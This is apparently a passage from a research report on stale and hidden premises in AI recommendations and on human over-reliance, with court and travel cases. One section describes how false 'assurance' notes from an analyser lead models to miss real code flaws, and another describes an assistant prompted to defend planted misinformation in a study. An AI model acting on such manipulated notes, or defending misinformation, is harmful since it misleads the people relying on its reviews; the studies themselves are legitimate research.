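A combination of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, reached an F1 of 0.816 when a match required only the right category. Its score fell to 0.66 when the description also had to identify the same decision as the reference. Judging by the number of assumptions it listed, about a third of its entries failed this stricter test, and it missed about a third of the reference assumptions. GPT-4o scored higher, but it was graded partly against lists it had produced itself. No individual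 model scored above 0.53 on security assumptions even under the easier rule, though the benchmark contains only five of them. All of these models are old as of late 2026, and stronger ones may extract assumptions more accurately.

Revision worked less well than extraction. Wu scored each edit from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete rewrite). AssumptionMiner's edits averaged 0.24, compared with 0.31 when a model edited the whole program in place and 0.55 when it started again. But only 83 percent of AssumptionMiner's revised programs compiled, compared with all of those from the other methods. One change often broke code that depended on another assumption. For example, replacing MD5 with a safer method can disrupt the lines that handle a wrong password. A developer could use AssumptionMiner's list to find the bad choice and then let a model edit the whole program.

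The question in the first step could also help with ordinary recommendations if it asks what the advice assumes that the request left open, and what else could have been true. For the blood lead answer, "the factory is in Ireland" is a realistic alternative that changes the advice. But Wu tested only code, where each choice must appear in the program. Advice in prose may depend on choices that don't appear in the text, so extracting those choices will probably be harder.

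### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, outlines an earlier version that includes the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and another rule on expressing uncertainty. Both were guidelines, the weakest kind of rule, which the context of a conversation can override. An app developer's request for short answers could plausibly do so. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, which is close to asking which premises are necessary.

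The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, puts more weight on good judgment where instructions do not cover a situation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that receives an ambiguous request should cover the possible meanings if it can, and seek clarification as needed. Models should also be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), so a model that has not looked up a price should not imply that it has.

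Another part of the new version could make models less likely to disclose their assumptions. In Mowshowitz's summary, models should use what they know of a user's history when relevant, silently or naturally if possible. Silent use spares users from hearing their own details repeated. But if an assistant silently applies an old note that the user manages a plant in Ohio, the user has no chance to correct it.

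Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. Both documents describe intended behaviour, which a model may not match. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In the causal-caution study, for example, GPT-5.5 named a specific alternative explanation in only 10 of 60 pieces of advice, even though OpenAI's guidelines on assumptions and uncertainty were already public in 2025.

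### The cost of too many caveats

A model could satisfy a rule on stating assumptions by listing all of them, but the list would be hard to use. Wu's programs average 3.8 assumptions in about 11 lines of code, or roughly one for every three lines. Only 5 of the 676 assumptions concern security. A developer who must read about empty lists and return formats every time may stop before reaching the assumption about passwords. Wu argues that missing an assumption is worse than listing a spurious one, because a developer can quickly reject a spurious one. This argument is convincing for a list of four items, but less so for a long report.

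Before answering the question about lead, a model could ask about the country, the state, whether any workers are pregnant, the date of the test and the laboratory's accuracy, but many users would give up, and some would not know the answers. Wu prefers stated assumptions partly because the user doesn't have to do anything before getting an answer. That advantage disappears if the model is about to do something that is hard to undo, such as placing an order, because the user may read the assumption too late.

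A vague caveat such as "Please consider carefully" takes up space without identifying anything to check, which is why it scored only 1 point on Okumura's scale. A specific caveat of about the same length, such as "The workflow changed in the same month", gives the manager something to investigate.

Zhang and Coston, Okumura and Wu scored what models wrote but didn't measure how readers used it, so their results don't establish how many assumptions an answer should state. A sensible rule is to state an assumption if it is a necessary premise and could plausibly be false for this user. The model can often do this by including a condition in the advice. For the lead question, it could write that a reading of 15 triggers neither more frequent testing nor removal under the US federal rule, but that an employer in the EU must arrange medical surveillance. The manager can then follow the part that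 applies to the factory's location.

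## Why readers accept fluent recommendations

The reader is often the last person with a chance to notice that a recommendation depends on an old rule or a hidden assumption. Many readers look nothing up and judge the answer by how long, detailed and confident it sounds, whether it lists sources, and whether its statements agree with one another. These cues work fairly well with human advisers, because someone who doesn't know a subject usually struggles to write a long, detailed and consistent account of it, but a language model can write one in seconds whether or not the answer is right.

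### Length and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading a model's explanation. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. These models are old, but the experiment mainly measured how people read explanations.

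With ordinary explanations, participants did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right one higher about 59 or 60 percent of the time. The models' internal probabilities for their answers would rank such a pair correctly 75 to 78 percent of the time, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were doubtful.

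In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to explain the answer at length, briefly or not at all. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They would rank a right answer above a wrong one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, a difference that could easily be chance. The phrase "I am sure" also greatly raised their confidence, although the researchers had assigned it regardless of whether the answer was right.

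Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' confidence followed accuracy more closely. Their own answers did not improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

Matching a recommendation's tone to the model's internal confidence may also do little about stale premises. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the usual measures of uncertainty do not reliably separate outdated knowledge from other errors.

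### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of explanations from those of sources. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions each, with prepared answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to three sources, in every combination. The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that matched the model's.

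| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers without sources, the share who were likely to ask one was 65 percent without an explanation and 28 percent with one.

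Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37 percent of the time if they opened a source, 24 percent if they left the links unopened, and about 20 percent if there were no links. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so reading the sources may not explain the whole gap. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Opening a link to a withdrawn guideline that supports the model's wrong answer may instead make the reader more confident in that answer.

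People can also trust an answer because it has links, even if they do not read them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

Lower trust does not always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows readers the evidence for each claim in an answer about research papers. Participants reported trusting the model less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The comparison involved only 26 people, so it could have missed a moderate change.

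Contradictions are a better warning sign, although readers often miss them. Three of the twelve wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the explanation gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

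The absence of a contradiction is much weaker evidence than the presence of one. All twelve explanations for right answers were consistent, but so were nine of the twelve for wrong ones. For a reader who began with even odds that an answer was right, finding no contradiction raises the odds only to 12 to 9, a probability of about 57 percent. Stale premises are especially likely to be consistent if they come from the same old rule, because its thresholds were written to fit together.

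### When an explanation helps and when it only persuades

In Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, participants had no practical way to check an answer. Each of 125 high school graduates judged eight answers to university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. DeepSeek R1 had written the answers. The researchers measured

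false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct.

Five groups of 25 people saw different text beside the answers. All figures are percentages.

| Text beside the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
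| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, and false trust was highest with no explanation. Arguments for and against gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 7 points below the group with no explanation. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgments, so a 7-point gap could be due to chance.

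The study provides clearer evidence that an explanation can feel helpful without improving judgment. Participants most often rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written them afterwards. Participants accepted 87 percent of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36 percent when they found it unhelpful. They judged 56 percent of the answers correctly when they found the reasoning helpful and 67 percent when they didn't.

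Experts may get more from an explanation because they can compare its steps with what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

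Part of this gain came from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favored the step-by-step format. But when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the formats were all right or all wrong, the explanations had no significant advantage.

Another group saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists gave it as their own 63 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 percent in the other two groups. The lists and the step-by-step explanations were both roughly 200 words long, so length alone does not explain how readily people follow wrong advice.

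### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review this research and separate three things that researchers often mix up. Scepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which may or may not reveal an error. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision. A person can doubt an answer and still use it, or reject it without checking it.

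The review classifies all 18 of its studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. If a warning label fails to change people's decisions, a study that measures only reliance cannot show whether they ignored the label, failed to check, or checked and found nothing wrong. The review found that general warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

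Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what people did before they accepted an error. They asked 77 participants to rank items for survival in a desert or on the moon, summarize an article about sneezing, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They instructed the assistant, which was based on GPT-4, to give plausible misinformation and defend it. The article task had 11 planted errors and the trip task had 20.

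A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. The researchers grouped similar stretches of activity and looked for those that went with many or few planted errors in the finished work. Five patterns stood out:

- **Copying:** People who accepted many errors pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who accepted few pasted one to three and sometimes edited them.
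- **Reading the task:** People who accepted few errors were more likely to read the task closely at the start, and some formed their own ideas before using the assistant.
- **Returning to the answer:** In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the assistant went back to its answer for each item. Others read it and then completed the ranking themselves.
- **Editing:** People who accepted few errors changed particular words and phrases. Those who accepted many scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text.
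- **Hesitating:** Some heavy users paused, questioned the assistant about a doubtful point and then accepted its reply. One wrote that they had discussed a disagreement with it "and it convinced me".

The last pattern came from only nine people, but it illustrates how people can doubt an answer and still not check it effectively. The participants asked the same system that had made the mistake, and a model may repeat an outdated fact when someone questions it.

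These behaviors don't necessarily cause over-reliance. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and the researchers told participants to use the assistant and warned that their pay might fall if they did not engage seriously. Some of the copying may therefore reflect time pressure or obedience.

People also differ in how readily they defer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave call adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They found more of it among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time.

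### The 2025 trial of 44 physicians

Professional knowledge and training in using AI do not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary diagnostic resources and optional recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers gave 22 physicians recommendations with serious errors inserted for three cases, and gave the other 22 recommendations without errors.

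Physicians scored each participant's diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group the participant was in. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent when half of the advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the group whose advice included errors.

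The averages include three cases in which the advice was sound for everyone. If the whole adjusted difference came from the other three, the errors caused a drop of about 28 points on each. About 70 percent of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the figures also include people who never saw the flawed advice.

The trial isolates the effect of errors in advice that physicians can choose to consult. It randomly assigned who received the errors and gave every group the same training, cases and time limit. It does not measure whether AI helps overall, because no group worked without it, and the rate of serious errors was artificially high. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points among 72 physicians.

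The 2025 trial also does not show how much fluent wording contributed, because both groups read fluent text. To measure this effect, researchers would have to present the same errors in terse or hesitant language. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

People can follow a machine even when it gives almost no explanation. The same review recounts an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have taught the radiologists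 to trust the system.

Effects in ordinary practice may be smaller. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes from consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, so the comparison gave no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments. But the notes could also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with what physicians would have written anyway.

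### When people discount good advice

People also reject correct AI advice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants gave a different answer from the model in 20 to 33 percent of the cases where it was correct. Steyvers and colleagues found that when people replaced a model's multiple-choice answer with their own, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right 39 percent of the time on those questions.

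Physicians can underuse a model too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic scores, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources. Some physicians with access to the model may have discounted good suggestions, but they may also have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

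Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of 1,298 members of the public in which a similar gap appeared. The models identified relevant medical conditions in 94.9 percent of cases when tested alone. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than people using their usual resources. Poor communication could explain this gap as well as distrust could.

The more accurate a model is, the more of its readers' errors come from rejecting good advice. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an answer rejected 32 percent of right answers and accepted 47 percent of wrong ones. At those rates, given 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90 percent of the time, they would reject about 290 right answers and accept 47 wrong ones. They would probably become more trusting as they learned how accurate the model was, but general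 suspicion would still make them reject many right answers. The aim is to doubt the premises most likely to be wrong, although a single accepted error can do more harm than many needless rejections.

### The untested case of stale premises

Most of these experiments used errors of any kind, either planted by the researchers or made by the model, and none compared stale premises with other errors. Blanchard and colleagues also found that no study in their review varied the type of content to test whether people examine some kinds of claims more closely than others.

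No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people accept a stale premise more readily than an invented one. The nearest test is the Copenhagen task, which Liu and colleagues describe as a situation in which AI may provide outdated information. However, the planted errors included wrong admission prices and places outside the city, with no indication that these details had ever been true. The participants, whose average age was 22, were also unlikely to remember Copenhagen's old prices.

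There is a good reason to think they might. A knowledgeable reader can often catch an invented figure because it conflicts with memory. A stale figure may agree with memory because the reader and the model both learned the old fact. Suppose a safety officer in Ireland has an 80 percent chance of remembering the old blood lead limit of 70 µg/dL and a 20 percent chance of remembering the current limit of 30. If the model's figure is either the old limit or the current one, a match with the officer's memory changes the odds as follows:

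odds that the figure is current after a match = odds before × 0.20 ÷ 0.80.

A match should therefore cut the odds to a quarter of what they were, but the officer will probably take it as confirmation. An invented limit of 45 would match neither memory, so it would be more likely to prompt a search.

Expertise could also help readers spot outdated figures, because specialists are more likely to hear about a change in their field. An experiment could separate these effects by recruiting people who learned a rule before it changed and people who learned it afterwards. Both groups would see current, outdated and invented figures in equally fluent answers, and the researchers would record whether participants doubted, checked and used each figure. If only the people who had learned the old rule accepted outdated figures more often than invented ones, the likely reason would be that the outdated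 figures matched what they remembered.

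## How a wrong premise reaches a decision

A model's answer often goes through several steps before anyone acts on it. A colleague or another program summarizes it, someone turns the summary into a plan, and a manager approves the plan. Each step tends to shorten the text, and the date, source and doubts attached to a premise are easy to cut.

### One premise in five steps

Suppose that in October 2026 a battery plant in Ireland asks an assistant to review its workers' blood lead results. The legal limit fell from 70 to 30 µg/dL in April, but the assistant finds a guidance page from 2023. One worker has a reading of 45.

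| Step | Text | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "A 2023 guidance page gives the limit as 70 µg/dL. The EU has proposed a lower one, so check for changes." | Nothing yet |
| Summary | "Official guidance gives the limit as 70 µg/dL." | The date and the doubt |
| Plan | "All workers are below the limit of 70, so nobody needs to change jobs." | The source |
| Approval | "Lead results: compliant. Next test in April." | The limit itself |
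| Action | The worker with a reading of 45 stays in the same job. | Everything |

Everyone in this invented example reasons sensibly. The summary has to be short, the planner needs a number, and the manager wants to know whether there is a problem. If the limit were still 70, the plan would follow from it. The first answer included the limit, its source and when someone last checked it. But the manager sees only the word "compliant" and would have to ask for those details to find the error.

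The approval can also become a source. If an assistant retrieves the file next year, "compliant" will look like something the company established, although it came from one old web page. Writing "70 µg/dL (2023 guidance page, not checked since)" at every step would add six words and give the manager a reason to check the figure.

### Why an assurance gets less scrutiny than a warning

The word "compliant" assures the next reader that there is nothing to look for. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that language models check such assurances less than they check warnings. They asked models to decide whether pieces of code had a security flaw, and gave each model notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

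The code came in pairs, one version with a real flaw and one after programmers had fixed it. For some flawed versions, the researchers wrote a false assurance, such as a note that line 12 checks a value when it does not. For some fixed versions, they wrote a false alarm, claiming that a check was missing when it was there. They compared each model's verdicts after reading these false notes with its verdicts after reading true notes about the same operations. The table shows the percentages for one model, deepseek-chat.

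| False note | Correct verdicts with true notes | Correct verdicts with the false note | Answers that disputed the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance about flawed code | 75 | 64 | 28 |
| Alarm about fixed code | 67 | 79 | 80 |

The false alarms improved the verdicts. They apparently prompted the model to look for the missing check, which it found, whereas the false assurances gave it a reason not to look.

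Liu and Gao then tested seven models they had not used before. They measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, again compared with true notes. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 16 percentage points further than false alarms did (95 percent confidence interval, 10 to 24). In four of the seven models, false assurances significantly reduced the detection of real flaws, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the study's 11 model configurations. The models all came from four Chinese developers, so the results may not apply to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

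The difficulty of refuting an assurance, which requires the model to establish that something is absent, explains at most part of the gap. Deepseek-chat could usually find the error but often did not check for it. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms.

The false notes in this experiment were fabricated rather than outdated, but Liu and Gao list stale results among the possible causes of a wrong guarantee, and a stale result would reach the model in the same form. For example, if an analyser reports that a check exists and a programmer deletes the check the next day, the report still reads like a correct one.

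Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. An instruction that presented assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but only by a statistically insignificant 8 points on new ones. A separate check worked better. In a first call, the model compares every note with the code. In a second, it judges the code after seeing both the notes that passed and those that the code contradicts. On new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent, without lowering accuracy when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved only from 78 to 84 percent, which could be chance. The method doubles the number of calls.

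This remedy works only if the code is available. Nothing in the battery plant's file would contradict the limit of 70, so a separate check there would also need the current law.

### The arithmetic of several premises

A recommendation with several necessary premises can be doubtful even when each premise looks safe. Suppose it has eight, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, and that whether one is true has no bearing on the others. The chance that all eight are true is

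0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, or 66 percent.

There is therefore a 34 percent chance that at least one of the eight premises is false. With 14 such premises, the chance that all are true falls just below one half. To be 95 percent sure that all eight are true, someone would need to be about 99.4 percent sure of each.

The 66 percent figure assumes that the premises are independent. If no two of them could be false at once, the eight 5 percent risks would add up to 40 percent, leaving a 60 percent chance that all are true. If they could only be false together, that chance would be 95 percent. If we don't know how the premises are related, the chance could be anywhere from 60 to 95 percent.

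### Premises from one old source

Premises often fail together because they come from the same document. The assistant at the battery plant might take the limit, the threshold for extra tests and the rule for returning to work from the same 2023 page. If a new regulation has replaced them all, all three are wrong. When each source has a 95 percent chance of being current and its premises stand or fall together, the chance that everything is true depends on the number of sources:

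P(all true) = 0.95ˢ, where s is the number of independent sources.

In this calculation, eight premises from two sources are all true about 90 percent of the time, and eight from one source 95 percent of the time. Relying on fewer sources therefore makes an error less likely, but also larger and harder to notice. When eight independent premises include an error, there is an 83 percent chance that only one is false, and it may conflict with the other seven. If all eight come from one outdated page, they are all false but consistent with each other, though one check of whether the page is current would expose them all.

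The same reasoning applies to asking several models. Suppose a legal limit is either the old figure or the new one, with even odds, and each of three models gives the current figure 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and all three give the same figure, the odds that it is current are

(0.8 ÷ 0.2)³ = 64 to 1.

If the models learned from the same old pages and always give the same answer, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are only 4 to 1. Even partial overlap removes most of the benefit. If the models give a shared answer half the time and answer independently the other half, the odds are

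(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³) ≈ 6.3 to 1.

The figure then has an 86 percent chance of being current, compared with 98 percent for independent models and 80 percent for a single model.

Nobody appears to have measured this overlap directly for stale premises, but there are signs that it is large. Models from different developers recommended the same few old versions of software libraries, and most of the models that Liu and Gao tested leaned the same way when they read the same false notes. Models that search the web may also find the same outdated page. Agreement among three models is therefore a poor substitute for looking up the law.

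### Tracing an error through product advice

When a recommendation is wrong, it helps to know which step introduced the error. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) divides a model's advice about what to buy into six stages, lists 19 ways the advice can fail, and specifies the evidence needed to establish each failure. The table condenses that list.

| Stage | Possible failures | Evidence needed |
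|---|---|---|
| Facts from the request | Omits a relevant fact; invents one; changes who wants something, or whether they want it | The user's own words |
| Added beliefs | Draws an unsupported inference; presents an assumption as the user's; contradicts the request | Where each belief came from |
| Requirements | Omits one; records a wrong value; confuses a requirement with a preference; ignores that no product can meet them all; rules out a type the user allowed | The wording, values and units in the request, and what products exist |
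| Candidates | Considers too few; includes one that does not exist or is unavailable; includes one from the wrong tier | Availability and features at the relevant place and date |
| Filtering | Discards a suitable product; keeps an unsuitable one | The lists before and after filtering |
| Ranking | Conflicts with the user's priorities; picks a product its own explanation argues against; changes its pick when the request is repeated | The stated priorities, the explanation and repeated answers |

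Outdated premises fit several of the 19 failures, though none is called "stale". A model that recommends a discontinued car has included an unavailable candidate, and one that relies on last year's price may keep a car the user can no longer afford. Confirming either error requires evidence from the time of the purchase. The list also covers the losses in the battery plant example. A model can drop the source of a belief and present the belief as the user's, or drop a qualification and turn a preference into a requirement.

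Hallak and colleagues' main example is a parent who wants a car with at least six seats for no more than $20,000. The model first records both requirements correctly, then changes the minimum to five seats when it lists the conditions for choosing a car. Even if it makes no mistakes after that, it can still recommend a five-seat car. A simple program catches this error by comparing the numbers in the request with those in the model's list and flagging any that differ by more than 10 percent. The program would miss a budget that had risen to $21,500, and the researchers note that a real check must use the user's exact requirement.

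The stages are linked, so correcting one error means going back over what depended on it. Hallak and colleagues propose starting with five checks:

1. Has the model left out a fact?
2. Has it invented one?
3. Has it changed who wants something, or whether they want it?
4. Has it presented its own assumption as the user's?
5. Has it considered too few products?

After correcting any of these, the reviewer repeats the later checks on the new version. If the minimum goes back to six seats, the reviewer must remove any five-seat cars that passed the filter, and the ranking may change. Correcting only the number would leave a five-seat car at the top of the list. The same problem occurs when a model continues a calculation from a wrong intermediate value.

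An experiment with Llama-70B gives a reason to check the final answer as well as the corrected step. Researchers gave the model a ready-made list of facts from each of 400 car requests. Its recommendations matched a car mentioned in online replies to the same request 22.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.9 percent without the list. Supplying correct facts at the start therefore doesn't guarantee a different recommendation. The result doesn't mean correct facts are useless, since the model could rewrite them and the replies were not always good advice.

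The framework is more useful as a guide for a reviewer than as an automatic detector. The program that looked for invented facts agreed with an AI assistant's labels in only 36 percent of the answers the assistant could judge, often because it flagged paraphrases as inventions. The framework's need for evidence is also a serious limit. The researchers checked 3,129 car recommendations against one narrow kind of requirement, the type of transmission or which wheels are driven. They confirmed 34 violations and 356 correct recommendations, but for nearly all of the other 2,739 they couldn't establish whether the car met the requirement.

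### Overruled decisions in a court filing

The best-documented real cases come from courts, where an opponent and a judge may check each premise and the judge publishes the result. In January 2025, the lawyer Raja Rajan wanted to appeal immediately against a ruling that he had partly violated a court order. He had ChatGPT write two motions and filed them without reading the decisions they cited. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that five of those citations were faulty in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* (2025).

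| Decision cited | What was wrong | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|
| *Eavenson* (1985) | A Supreme Court decision of 1999 had overruled it on the point at issue | Stale |
| *Dow Chemical Canada* (2009) | The court that issued it reversed it in 2012 | Stale |
| *Degen* (1996) | It concerns a different legal question | Never true |
| *McNally* and *Behm* | They do not exist | Never true |

*Eavenson* mattered most to the argument. The motion cited it for the premise that a lawyer can immediately appeal an order to pay the other side's legal fees. That premise had been out of date for about 25 years, so a model with a later knowledge cutoff might still have relied on it.

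Rajan could have checked all five citations. The court noted that a quick look in Westlaw or Lexis, two legal databases that record how later courts treated a decision, would have exposed the two stale ones. He had to pay a $2,500 penalty and take a one-hour course on AI and legal ethics. He seemed to defend just *Eavenson*, calling it a "proper citation" that courts had only partly overturned. An overruled decision is easier to defend than an invented one because it is real and once supported the argument.

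In April 2026, the judge in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* fined Rajan another $5,000 for a motion with erroneous citations, at least one of them made up (Scott, 2026). By then, the judge had a standing order that required anyone who used AI for citations to certify that they had verified every one. Rajan argued that the order did not clearly require a human to do the checking.

Other courts have found similar errors. Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-generated mistakes includes *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado case from November 2025 in which a lawyer's filing relied on a repealed law. The court imposed a $3,000 fine and later added $25,000 in costs. The filing also contained four invented and four misrepresented decisions, so the repealed law accounts for only part of that sum. The database also includes *Tolbert v. State*, decided in Georgia in January 2026,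 in which a filing included an overturned decision and false quotations. The court referred the lawyer to the state bar. In both cases, Charlotin inferred the use of AI from the filing.

### A visa rule that changed twice

Travellers often have no one to check a premise before an airline or border officer does. In March 2025, the Australian marketing strategist Mark Pollard was stranded at a Chilean airport and missed a conference after ChatGPT told him he did not need a visa, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025).

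The premise was stale. Australians once paid a fee on arrival, but from 9 May 2020 Chile required them to get an electronic visa in advance, according to the Embassy of Chile in Australia's *Reciprocity Fee*. Pollard could have found the rule on an official website for free. It is not known whether ChatGPT's answer came from old pages or was a guess that happened to match the old rule.

The same premise became true again on 17 September 2025, when Chile dropped the visa requirement, according to the country's tourism site (Chile Travel, 2025). EIG Law's *Chile Removes Visa Requirement for Australian Citizens* reports that the change was unexpected and took effect immediately. Even a page checked the day before would therefore have been out of date.

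In August 2026, an Australian minister used what appears to be Pollard's case to warn young travellers about AI. In *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026), published by Australia's foreign ministry, he advised them to check the government's travel site, which he said takes "a couple of clicks". This advice was sound, but he did not mention that Chile had since dropped the visa requirement, so a listener who remembered only the example would have learned another outdated rule.

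A Spanish couple missed a flight to Puerto Rico after asking ChatGPT about a visa. Its answer left out the ESTA, an online authorization they needed to enter US territory, and airline staff refused to let them board, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport*. Nothing in the article suggests that a rule had recently changed. The false premise was an unstated assumption that travellers who need no visa need no other permission. Checking the official entry requirements would have corrected it.

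### How often the premise is stale

Outdated rules account for a small share of counted errors. In personal finance, Saturn, a firm that sells technology to financial advisers, asked 18 models each of 121 questions five times. The 17 current models failed 57 percent of the time, as Randall (2026) reported in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. Out-of-date guidance accounted for 2.3 percent of the failures, or about 1.3 percent of all answers, and invented rules accounted for 6.1 percent of the failures. Most failures were omissions, since an answer had to include every required figure, rule, warning and deadline to pass. Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that consumers' chatbots are unreliable.

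The share is even smaller in law, at 0.6 percent. Spellbook, a legal software company, counts 38 overturned decisions or repealed provisions among 6,484 catalogued errors. The true share is probably higher, because a judge can more easily miss an overruled decision than one that does not exist.

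## Choosing which premises to check

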